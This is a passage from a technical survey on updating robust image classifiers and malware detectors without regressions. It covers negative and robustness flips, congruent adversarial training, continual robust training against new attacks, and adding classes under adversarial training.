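At the best setting, flips fell by almost two-thirds and error rose by 0.18 points. Distilling only from the old model's correct answers (α = 0) worked poorly. Yan and colleagues think the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour on all the pictures before it can avoid flips. Giving more weight in the ordinary loss to the pictures the old model got right, without distillation, lowered flips a little on ImageNet but raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and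 animals.

Much of the consistency comes from changing fewer of the old model's predictions. By the flip identity, the update without the penalty corrected the old model's mistakes on 6.39% of the pictures, and the update with the best setting did so on only 2.12%. Making fewer corrections did little harm to accuracy in this test, because a second ResNet-18 is no better than the first. When the new model was a larger ResNet-50, the penalty cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92%, but it cut positive flips by more, from 9.28% to 6.63%, so error rose from 25.85% to 26.53%.

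Yan and colleagues got even fewer flips by averaging the scores of 16 separately trained networks for each version. The flip rate between two such groups was 1.70%, and it kept falling as the groups grew, even after the error rate had levelled off. But every prediction takes 16 times the computation. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes keeping the old model running and, for each input, choosing between the two models' answers or combining them, which also takes extra computation.

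### Adding the attack

Those results concern unaltered pictures. Angioni and colleagues extended the loss to attacked ones. Their simpler version, positive-congruent adversarial training, searches within the budget for the change that makes the whole loss largest, then trains on the altered picture. It still pulls the new model towards the old one everywhere, even though a developer planning an update often already has a better model.

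Robustness-congruent adversarial training uses that better model, which Angioni and colleagues call the source model:

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[\gamma L\big(y_i,f(x_i')\big)+\alpha D\big(f(x_i'),f_{\text{src}}(x_i')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb 1[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_i')=y_i]\,D\big(f(x_i'),f_{\text{old}}(x_i')\big)\Big]$$

The three weights sum to 1. The γ term rewards the new model for predicting the correct label under attack. The α term keeps the new model close to the source model, so that it doesn't lose the average robustness that justified the update. The β term pulls the new model towards the old one, but only on altered pictures that the old model labels correctly.

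In an update from M2 to M5, two of the seven RobustBench models that Angioni and colleagues ranked by robustness, M2 is the old model and M5 is the source. Training goes like this:

1. Start the new model as a copy of M5. M2 and the original M5 stay fixed throughout.
2. Take a batch of training pictures and search within the budget for changes that raise the three-term loss as much as possible.
3. Run all three models on the altered pictures. Where M2 gives a wrong label, leave out the term with β.
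4. Update the new model's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
5. Carry on through the training set, 12 times in all.

The check tests M2 on a single altered picture, selected for its effect on the new model's loss. M2 may label that picture correctly and still be vulnerable to a different change, so the β term doesn't pick out exactly the pictures on which M2 resists attack.

Angioni and colleagues trained with a one-step attack from a random starting point to save time. They trained on 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and used the other 10,000 to choose among four settings of the loss weights, picking the one with the fewest flips of both kinds. All four settings give the true labels a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1, so the method is mostly distillation from two robust models. The RobustBench models had probably already trained on those 10,000 pictures, so flips on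 them may not reliably predict flips on new pictures.

### Results for ten updates

Angioni and colleagues compared the methods on ten updates in which the new model had better clean and robust accuracy than the old one. Each method fine-tuned the new model. These are the average changes, in percentage points, compared with installing the new model as it was:

| Training | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness flips |
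|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Positive-congruent adversarial | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Positive-congruent training had the best clean results but severely damaged robustness. The most extreme case was the update from M2 to M5. Without further training, M5 had a clean error of 12.89% and a robust error of 40.65%. Positive-congruent training lowered clean error to 5.35% but raised robust error to 84.05%. M2 had resisted attacks on 1,119 of the 2,000 test images, and the retrained M5 failed on 807 of those.

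Training only on clean pictures moved M5 along the tradeoff, towards an ordinary network with high clean accuracy and little robustness. Its robust accuracy is 40 points below M2's, which requires at least 800 robustness flips, so the drop in average robustness accounts for all but seven of the 807.

A developer who looked only at clean results would have seen a large improvement, with negative flips falling from 3.27% to 1.12%. Most of that drop came from the lower error rate. As a share of the flips expected if the old and new models' mistakes were unrelated, negative flips fell only from 30% to 25%.

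Distillation from a robust model, M2, didn't preserve robustness because the penalty compared the two models only on clean pictures, and networks that agree on those can behave very differently on slightly perturbed ones. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, trained a ResNet-50 to match the outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The ResNet-50 reached 83.72% clean accuracy but only 2.83% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Copying a different robust network gave 20.89% robust accuracy, still less than half the 48.49% from adversarial training.

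Positive-congruent training raised robust error by 15 to 43 points in the four updates to M5, but by 4 to 6 points in the four updates to M7. Adding the attack to the training reduced the average damage but did not eliminate it. When M3 replaced M2, positive-congruent adversarial training cut robustness flips from 5.15% to 3.15%, the largest cut by any method in any of the ten updates, but it increased them in the other nine.

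Robustness-congruent training is the only one of the three that lowered robustness flips on average, and it did so by only 0.18 points, fewer than four of the 2,000 test pictures. Across the ten updates, the change ranged from a fall of 0.85 points to a rise of 1.00, and in three of them the trained model had more robustness flips than plain replacement. The largest rise was in the update from M6 to M7, from 80 pictures to 100. With that much variation, the average improvement could easily be chance.

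The clean results are more convincing. Clean error fell in all ten updates, and robust error hardly changed on average. By the break-even formula, plain replacement would be better only if attackers altered more than 85% of the inputs. The method looks useful for recovering some clean accuracy while keeping average robustness, though that isn't quite its intended purpose.

It's also unclear how much the old model contributes. Angioni and colleagues didn't compare their method with plain adversarial fine-tuning, or with a version that leaves out the term for the old model. Twelve more passes of adversarial training, with a term that keeps the model close to the source model, might work just as well. All ten updates use CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that their method only reduces the loss of robustness on individual images.

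### Learning under a non-regression constraint

Angioni and colleagues also proved a theorem about updates of this kind. Suppose training picks, from some family of classifiers, the one with the lowest average loss on a training set D. The classifier must also keep its loss below a limit on D₀, the training examples that the old model handled:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \hat L(f, D) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat L(f, D_0)\le\hat\tau$$

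The loss counts clean errors for ordinary flips, and inputs on which some permitted change causes an error for robustness flips. The classifier f* solves the same problem for the whole distribution, with a limit of τ. The theorem shows that the true loss of the learned classifier approaches that of f* as the number of examples n grows, and the gap typically shrinks like 1/√n. If the learned classifier's loss on inputs that the old model handled exceeds τ, that excess also shrinks to zero. Learning without the constraint generally has the same rate.

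The proof is short. Assume that training loss and true loss differ by at most B for every classifier in the family, and by at most B₀ when measured only on inputs that the old model handled. Both margins shrink as examples accumulate. Set the training limit slightly looser than the real one, at τ + B₀. Then f* meets it and is one of the candidates, so the training loss of the learned classifier can't be higher than that of f*. This gives

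$$L(\hat f)\;\le\;\hat L(\hat f)+B\;\le\;\hat L(f^*)+B\;\le\;L(f^*)+2B$$

On the inputs that the old model handled, the true loss is at most the training limit plus B₀, which is τ + 2B₀.

The theorem compares the trained model with f*, the best classifier *that meets the constraint*, so the constraint itself can still lower clean accuracy. In the invented distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a new model that has to keep all the robustness of the first-feature classifier can't exceed 95% clean accuracy, although at least 99.8% is possible without the constraint. The theorem holds here, but it guarantees only that training will approach the 95% classifier.

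The theorem also assumes that the old model is independent of the training examples, but successive image classifiers often learn from the same pictures. In practice, developers replace the constraint with a penalty on differences in scores and can only approximate the minimum. The theorem also covers positive-congruent training, with clean error as the loss, so it does not rule out a collapse in robustness like the one in the update from M2 to M5.

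### Distillation for malware detectors

Ghiani and colleagues added focal distillation to the Android detectors that they had followed over time, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 and the previous version as the old model. The results below are for the small neural network. Each cell gives the figure without the penalty, then the figure with it:

| Dataset | Training method | Malware flips | Share of malware detected |
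|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | New data only | 3.17% → 1.05% | 84.00% → 83.68% |
| ELSA | Synaptic Intelligence | 3.40% → 1.19% | 83.87% → 83.09% |
| TESSERACT | Synaptic Intelligence | 2.92% → 1.75% | 85.01% → 81.18% |
| TESSERACT | A-GEM | 2.83% → 2.51% | 85.06% → 78.04% |

(Synaptic Intelligence discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. A-GEM uses a small store of old examples to limit the harm that new training does to old knowledge.)

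On ELSA, a detector trained with the penalty on only new data had about as few flips as one retrained on all the data so far, which had 1.16%, and it raised fewer false alarms. For a convolutional network on ELSA, the penalty cut flips from 7.08% to 3.35%, but the network detected less malware.

On TESSERACT the tradeoff is harder to accept. With Synaptic Intelligence, the penalty prevented about 1.2 flips (newly missed apps) per hundred malicious apps at each update, but the detector missed 3.8 more per hundred overall. Part of the fall in flips may come from the lower detection rate, because an update can't newly miss malware that the previous detector already missed. Full retraining did far better on both measures, with 0.54% flips and 92.28% of malware detected, so it is the better option for a company that can afford it.

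The penalty helped more clearly in sorting malware into families, where each update added ten new families. With Synaptic Intelligence, accuracy rose from 72.46% to 78.12% and flips fell from 9.76% to 7.42%.

These are again ordinary flips. The detectors had no adversarial training, so they probably had little robustness to lose. Anyone who applies the same penalty to a detector hardened against evasion should remeasure its robustness, given what happened to M5.

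### Keeping margins when classes are added

Focal distillation helps less when an update adds classes. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, the old model covered 500 ImageNet classes and the new one covered all 1,000. Focal distillation lowered the flip rate only from 8.05% to 7.37%.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, from November 2025, offers an explanation for negative flips and a remedy. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Adding new classes reduces the old classes' margins, so a slight shift in the decision boundary can overturn an answer that used to be safe.

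The remedy gives the new classes a head start during training. If z is the list of scores, the loss for a picture of class y is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y+\Delta_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\Delta_j}}$$

where Δ is a constant k for each new class and 0 for each old one. Take a picture of a cat, an old class, that scores 3 for cat and 1 for lynx, a new class. With only these two classes, the ordinary loss is about 0.13. With k = 4, lynx counts as 5 and the loss is 2.13. Training has to widen the cat's lead from 2 to 6 to bring the loss back to 0.13. After training, the head start disappears and the wider lead remains.

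The model does worse on new classes, such as lynx, because training requires a smaller lead for the correct class's score on their images. Margin-preserving training therefore adds focal distillation from two models, the old one and a separate one trained on all the classes in the ordinary way.

When a CIFAR-100 model went from 50 classes to 100, the full method reduced flips from 14.04% to 9.26%, while positive-congruent training reduced them to 11.94%. On ImageNet, the full method reduced flips from 9.15% to 6.09%. It also slightly lowered error over all classes on both datasets. Both parts of the method matter, since the head start alone only reduced flips to 7.71% on ImageNet and raised error from 32.88% to 34.13%. The method requires training a second model and searching for a suitable k, which was 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet.

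The experiments include no adversarial attacks. A class can score far above the others on an image that is close to the decision boundary, because small changes to the image can change the scores sharply. So there's no reason yet to expect this method to reduce robustness flips.

### Carrying robustness to a new architecture

An update may also bring a new network design, and developers then usually have to repeat adversarial training from the beginning. IBM Research's *Improving the efficiency of adversarial robustness defenses* makes the point that most well-known techniques deal with how to produce a secure model and neglect how to maintain one. Robust representation matching, the method that Vaishnavi and colleagues proposed, reduces the cost of maintenance by using an existing robust network as a teacher:

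$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\lambda\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + d\big(g(x),\,g_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the new network's last internal layer, and d measures how much that list differs from the teacher's. Training uses only clean pictures and involves no attack.

Matching activations constrains the new network far more than matching outputs, because the last internal layer in these experiments has 512 activations, while a CIFAR-10 network has only ten outputs. Vaishnavi and colleagues add that an accurate teacher's outputs closely resemble the true labels, which the new network already gets in training. With the same ResNet-18 teacher and ℓ2 budget as before, matching activations gave 46.18% robust accuracy, compared with 2.83% for matching outputs.

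They then trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of AutoPGD:

| Training method | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,808 minutes | 85.50% | 48.38% |
| Faster adversarial training | 193 minutes | 83.73% | 50.47% |
| Matching a ResNet-18 | 32 minutes | 80.32% | 48.67% |
| Matching a VGG11 | 30 minutes | 76.17% | 49.30% |

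The fairest comparison is with the faster form of adversarial training. Matching takes about a sixth as long, or a little over a third if the developer has to train the teacher first. With the ResNet-18 teacher, clean accuracy is 3.4 points lower and robust accuracy 1.8 points lower. Raising the weight λ far enough increases clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

The losses are larger in harder cases. On Restricted ImageNet, a ResNet-50 taught by AlexNet took 13.7 hours to train instead of 253.7, but clean accuracy fell from 95.47% to 88.19% and robust accuracy from 84.36% to 67.90%. The method also works poorly when the new network is much simpler than its teacher, which matters most to someone replacing a large model with a small one. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, a ResNet-50 taught by another ResNet-50 reached 47.54% robust accuracy, but a VGG11 with the same teacher reached only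 23.74%.

Later in the same year, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, did something similar for provable robustness. They used randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes a vote. If the correct label wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, no change with an ℓ2 length below

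$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R is about 0.58.

The new network learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on noisy pictures. This works here, probably because the noise makes the two networks agree throughout a neighbourhood of each picture.

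Vaishnavi and colleagues updated a CIFAR-10 classifier three times in a row, each time training a network of a different design with the previous network as its teacher. The first teacher had a robustness guarantee of at least 0.5 on 57.42% of the test pictures. The next three networks had that guarantee on 58.31%, 60.01% and 58.69%, so repeated copying didn't reduce robustness. Training networks of these three designs from one teacher took about 12 hours, compared with 96 hours for the original certified method.

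On ImageNet, larger students only matched the robustness of their smaller teachers. In one case both had an average guaranteed radius of 0.684, while certified training of the larger network from scratch gave 0.820. A developer who relies on transfer may therefore keep the old model's robustness but miss the additional robustness a better design could have provided.

Both papers report averages and no flips, so it remains unknown whether a student resists the same pictures as its teacher.

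## Updating a model for new attacks or a larger budget

A model sometimes needs an update because its requirements have changed. Researchers may publish a kind of attack that the model wasn't trained on, the model's owner may decide that the old budget was too small, or the model may have to recognise new classes. The quickest response is usually fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further, but this can erase robustness the model already had.

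New attacks are a particular problem for malware detectors. *REPLICANT* (2026) adversarially trained two detectors while holding back some of the ways an attacker can alter a program. Both detectors became less robust as the attacker gained the missing techniques a few at a time.

### Two error limits and a grace period

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that defenders should plan for such updates, and defined a goal called continual adaptive robustness. Let K(t) be the set of attacks that the defender knows about at time t. The union loss of the current model h is its average loss when each input faces whichever known attack hurts it most:

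$$\mathcal L(h,t)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} \ell\big(h(P(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here P(x) is the input x after attack P. If the loss counts errors, an input is scored as correct only when every known attack on it fails. The union accuracy is the share of such inputs.

For a grace period Δt after the defender learns of a new attack, the union loss may reach a loose limit, δ_unknown. At all other times it must stay within a stricter limit, δ_known. The 2024 definition also limits clean error at all times. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, proposed the first method designed for this goal but dropped the limit on clean error. Under their version, an update can lose a lot of clean accuracy and still pass, because clean error only has to stay below the much higher error under attack.

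One simple strategy is to retrain from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new one appears, but this requires a long grace period. Another is to train a single model to resist attacks that nobody has described yet. Such a model needs no updates, but on a benchmark cited in the 2024 paper, the best one was only 3.3% accurate against the worst attack.

The definition assumes that the defender finds out how the new attack works and can run it on labelled training images. A defender who has only suspicious inputs doesn't know their true labels, and an attacker could plant misleading inputs.

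### Why fine-tuning forgets an old attack

Continual robust training first trains a model adversarially against the first known attack, then fine-tunes it briefly for each new one. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 100 passes through the data and fine-tuned it for 10 passes per new attack. The four attacks were ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, slight spatial warping, ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, and colour shifts.

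If fine-tuning uses only the new attack, the loss no longer depends on the old one. Any weight change that helps against the new attack lowers the loss, even if it destroys resistance to the old attack. The same kind of forgetting occurs in continual learning when the data change.

Some of the loss could instead come from a real conflict between the two attacks. Dai and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network on spatial distortion. Training on the new attack alone lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.44% to 31.14%. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture lowered it only to 44.13%, and accuracy against spatial distortion was slightly higher than with the new attack alone (57.38% versus 55.88%). About 13 of the 20 lost points were therefore avoidable.

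Reusing old attacks during fine-tuning is called replay. It's easier here than in most continual learning, because a defender who still has the training images can always generate the old attacks again. But trying every known attack on every image is slow. Croce and Hein proposed a faster method in 2022 that uses one attack per batch, chosen in proportion to the model's recent error rate under that attack. If the model fails on 30% of images under one attack and 45% under another, the first attack gets 40% of the batches and the second gets 60%.

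### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues also looked for a way to make robustness to one attack carry over to another. Write h(x) for the network's list of class scores, and let x′ and x″ be the same picture after two different attacks. Suppose the loss never changes by more than M times the distance that the scores move. Then

$$\big|\ell(h(x'),y)-\ell(h(x''),y)\big|\;\le\; M\,\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\;\le\; M\big(\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x'')-h(x)\|_2\big)$$

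The second step applies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two attacked outputs is at most the sum of their distances from the clean output. If one attack moves the scores by 0.5 and the other by 1.5, the attacked outputs are at most 2 apart, and the losses differ by at most 2M.

Now let r₁(x) be the furthest that the first attack can move the scores of picture x, and r₂(x) the furthest that the second can. If ℒ₁ and ℒ₂ are the average losses under the two attacks, then for a random sample of n pictures, with high probability,

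$$\mathcal L_1(h)-\mathcal L_2(h)\;\le\;\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

where D is a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. A network whose scores barely move under either attack must have similar losses under both. Dai and colleagues therefore add one of these distances to the training loss as a penalty, called adversarial ℓ2 regularization:

$$\mathcal L(h)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r(x_i)$$

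Here r(x) is the furthest the attack used in training can move the scores, m is the number of training images and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty resembles the stability term in TRADES but uses an ordinary distance between scores instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search for the largest movement takes a single step to save time.

The bound limits only the gap between two losses, so both losses can still be high. For example, a network that gave every picture the same scores would have no gap but would be useless. The bound also applies to two attacks on the same model, so it can't guarantee that an updated model will keep the old model's robustness. The usual losses don't quite satisfy its assumptions, since cross-entropy has no upper limit and an error count jumps at the decision boundary. The evidence for the penalty is therefore mainly experimental.

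### Four attacks in a row on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, the network first trained against the ℓ2 attack, and each update used only the newest attack. The first figure in each cell is accuracy without the penalty, and the second is accuracy with it in both initial training and fine-tuning:

| After training on | Clean | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% / 89.43% | 69.70% / 69.84% | 2.08% / 48.23% | 28.41% / 34.00% | 44.94% / 65.46% |
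| Spatial | 80.89% / 87.24% | 45.45% / 62.22% | 54.50% / 61.50% | 6.09% / 21.40% | 41.98% / 70.87% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% / 88.74% | 70.53% / 69.15% | 11.17% / 47.33% | 41.63% / 42.08% | 63.46% / 68.62% |
| Recolouring | 90.41% / 90.45% | 66.47% / 61.58% | 3.93% / 25.77% | 29.60% / 27.43% | 69.03% / 69.26% |

Without the penalty, the first update lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 24.25 points. By the flip identity, the updated model must fail under the ℓ2 attack on at least 35% of the pictures where the old model resisted it. With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell by 7.62 points, which implies failure on at least 11% of those pictures.

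The penalty also helped before the first update. A network trained only against the ℓ2 attack had almost no resistance to spatial distortion, but with the penalty it classified nearly half of the distorted images correctly. This matters during the grace period, when the old model is still in use.

Suppose a model may have up to 70% error during a five-hour grace period and up to 50% afterwards. When spatial distortion attacks appear, the unregularized model immediately exceeds the limit, with about 98% error. The regularized model's error is at most 69%, even if the attacker can choose among all four attacks. Fine-tuning it takes 4.24 hours and lowers its error on the two known attacks to 45%, so it meets both limits. Without the regularization penalty, the fine-tuned model's error is 59%. Once the ℓ∞ attack is added, no method in the study, including retraining from scratch, gets below 50%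 error on CIFAR-10.

The penalty slowed forgetting, but accuracy against spatial distortion still fell from 61.50% to 25.77% over the next two updates. Accuracy against the ℓ2 attack recovered when the network trained on the ℓ∞ attack, presumably because both attacks alter pixel values in similar ways, unlike spatial distortion, which warps the image.

In initial training, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.74 points. The first update lowered it by another 2.19 points, compared with 10.28 points without the penalty, so the regularized model was more than six points ahead after the update. This is probably because initial training with the penalty gave the update a better starting point. When Dai and colleagues used the penalty only during fine-tuning, on ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet), it generally lowered clean accuracy.

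### Fine-tuning or retraining

An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so union accuracy is the fairest measure for comparing the methods. After all four attacks, it was:

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay with penalty | Fine-tuning on the worst attack | Retraining on the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
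| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

("Sampled replay" uses one attack per batch. "Worst attack" means trying every known attack on each picture and training on the most damaging one.)

Dai and colleagues write that regularized fine-tuning can outperform retraining on CIFAR-10. With ℓ2 as the first attack, it had higher average accuracy over the four attacks than the best retrained model (58.85% against 54.50%), but not higher union accuracy. Retraining was better on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-100 the regularization penalty sometimes made results worse.

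The choice of attack for initial training mattered more than the penalty. On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, models that started with ℓ∞ training and were then fine-tuned on the worst attack came within about a point of retraining. On CIFAR-10, they beat retraining by four points. But starting with ℓ∞ lowers clean accuracy even before any update. The initial CIFAR-10 model reached 85.93% with ℓ∞ training, compared with 91.17% with ℓ2.

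Fine-tuning is much faster than retraining. The last CIFAR-10 update took 3.35 hours with sampled replay and the penalty, and 8.45 hours with the worst attack for each picture. Retraining on the worst attack took 61 hours. Retraining with one random attack per batch took 13 hours but had a union accuracy of only 30.76%. Fine-tuning saves less time over the whole sequence because regularized initial training is slow. All four stages together took between 21 and 27 hours, depending on which of the paper's two timings for the initial stage is right.

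Fine-tuning also gives higher clean accuracy. When ℓ2 was the first attack, fine-tuning with sampled replay and the penalty gave 87.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.30% for retraining on the worst attack. By the break-even formula, the retrained model is better only if more than 57% of inputs contain the most damaging of the four attacks. This threshold is 32% for CIFAR-100 and 14% for ImageNette, where retraining gains much more robustness.

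A defender can also deploy a fine-tuned model within hours and replace it when retraining finishes. That seems the sensible choice when the new attack is very different from the old ones and there is enough computing time to retrain. If computing time is scarce, worst-attack fine-tuning from an ℓ∞-trained model is the best supported alternative, though the evidence comes from one study with small images and only two attack sequences.

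### Raising the budget of the same attack

An ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 allows every change that 8/255 allows, so a model's accuracy at 8/255 can't be lower than its accuracy at 12/255. Training at the larger budget therefore still covers the old attack, unlike training on spatial distortion. The updated model may still be less robust at 8/255 than the old one, because training it to resist larger changes lowers its accuracy somewhat.

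Dai and colleagues' tests of old and new attacks on ImageNette included budget increases, such as raising the ℓ∞ limit from 8/255 to 12/255. Across all the pairs of attacks, adding the penalty during fine-tuning usually raised union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, while accuracy on the old attack rose in some cases and fell in others. These tests compare fine-tuning with and without the penalty, so they don't measure how much the larger budget itself lowers accuracy.

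In the CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by about 1.7 points for each 1/255 added to the budget between 4/255 and 8/255. If that rate continued, raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 would lower clean accuracy by roughly another seven points.

If attackers stay at 8/255, training with a larger budget helps little. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports tests of fast training methods, which use a single attack step, with training budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and a test budget of 8/255. In the best case, a larger training budget raised robust accuracy from 48.14% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.29%. That trade is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 78% of inputs. Another method's robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to zero when its training budget rose to 12/255. Slower training with many attack steps can gain a little from a slightly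 larger budget, but according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, TRADES gains less, possibly because its weight on robustness already controls the tradeoff.

When the budget increases a lot, fine-tuning a robust model may work where retraining from scratch fails. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the training loss didn't fall when networks were adversarially trained from scratch at large budgets. Training worked at 16/255 and even 32/255 when it started from a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust at 8/255. Starting from a standard network didn't help. The old robust model is therefore worth keeping as a starting point. At 32/255, however, some perturbations may change what a person sees in the image.

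The budget can also rise during training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) notes that robust fine-tuning normally uses the full target budget throughout, and proposes a schedule that raises it gradually instead. The method is for pretrained models with no robustness, but a gradual increase might also suit a robust model moving from 8/255 to 12/255.

### Adding classes to a robust model

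New classes are harder to add than new attacks if the developer no longer has the old images, because the developer then has nothing to replay the old attack on. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) studied this case in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*. They split CIFAR-10 into five stages of two classes each and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on one stage at a time, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

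Distillation from the previous model is the obvious way to limit forgetting, but it conflicts with adversarial training. Suppose "cat" is an old class and "truck" a new one. An attack on a picture of a truck often works by raising the cat score. To learn the new class, the network has to lower that score, while distillation trains it to match the old model's cat score. Lowering the cat score on many attacked trucks can make the network forget how to recognize cats.

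Their method, FLAIR, separates the two jobs. If x′ is the attacked picture, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{new}}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{old}}\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)+\beta\,D\big(f(x')-f(x),\;f_{\text{old}}(x')-f_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

The first term uses only the scores of the new classes. The second uses only the scores of the old classes and keeps them close to the old model's. The third compares how far the attack moves each model's scores, with D measuring the difference. For a small change δ, that movement is approximately

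$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\;\approx\;\nabla f(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta$$

where ∇f is the slope of the scores and H describes their curvature. Robust networks have scores that change gently around each picture, and Cho and colleagues found that ordinary updates destroy this property. Matching the movements preserves it without the cost of computing slopes and curvature directly.

After all five stages, the CIFAR-10 results were:

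| Training | Stored old pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 18.98% | 16.27% |
| FLAIR | None | 43.64% | 17.02% |
| FLAIR with extra augmentation | None | 44.22% | 20.46% |
| Adversarial training | 2,000 | 52.73% | 23.86% |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.81% | 27.65% |
| FLAIR with extra augmentation | 2,000 | 61.29% | 30.06% |

The first row shows almost complete forgetting. A network that can recognize only the last two of ten classes can't score above 20%. Without stored pictures, FLAIR more than doubled clean accuracy but hardly changed robust accuracy, so much of what it retained about the old classes wasn't robust. Storing 2,000 pictures, 4% of the training set, improved both clean and robust accuracy.

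Even the best of these results is far below what ordinary adversarial training achieves on all ten classes at once. For that joint training, Wang and colleagues report 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy with the same design and budget. A developer who still has the old pictures should retrain on everything when the classes change, unless that is too expensive.

Recent results on the tradeoff are more encouraging. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses small adversarial changes to keep a model's behaviour stable as it learns a series of tasks. In most of its tests, robustness improved, forgetting decreased, and standard performance stayed level or rose.

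Replay still looks hard to replace. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of network-attack detectors, keeping a balanced store of old examples nearly eliminated forgetting, while methods that only restrict changes to the model still forgot too much. But flipping even 1% of the stored labels made the detector forget almost everything it had learned and left it unable to learn the current data. The stored labels therefore need as much protection as the model.

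## Deciding whether an updated model may replace the old one

Fine-tuning, retraining and distillation all produce a candidate model, but its average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to release it. When the CIFAR-10 network M5 replaced M3, robust error on 2,000 test pictures fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. M5 failed on 813 pictures, and M3 could have resisted attack on anywhere from none to all of them. Finding the actual number of these robustness flips, 126, requires comparing the two models' results on each picture.

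### What a release test has to measure

At a perturbation budget of zero, robust accuracy is the same as clean accuracy, and a robustness flip is the same as an ordinary negative flip. A tester can therefore run the same comparison at several budgets, starting from zero, and count at each one the inputs that only the old model classifies correctly and those that only the new model does.

Testing at only one perturbation budget can mislead. Someone who tested Balaji and colleagues' ImageNet networks only at 8/255 would have preferred the one trained with individual budgets to the one trained with a fixed budget, and would have missed its 13-point loss at 16/255.

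Evaluators also need to break down the losses by class and severity. The 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures include about 200 of each class, so if all 126 flips had been pictures of frogs, M5 would have lost robustness on most of the frogs with no change in the averages. Angioni and colleagues report only totals. In a malware detector, a newly missed threat and a new false alarm do different kinds of harm, and a combined count doesn't show which of them increased.

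Small groups give noisy results. A flip rate of 6.3% in a class of 200 pictures is about 13 flips, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%. With ten classes, one or two will probably look worrying by chance. With classes this small, a class-level check can detect a severe decline but will miss a modest one.

The age of the test data matters too. Ghiani and colleagues define two flip rates, one on data from earlier periods and one on data from the current and later periods. An updated malware detector can still detect the older malware its predecessor caught but do worse than its predecessor on next quarter's threats.

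### A paired test for M3 and M5

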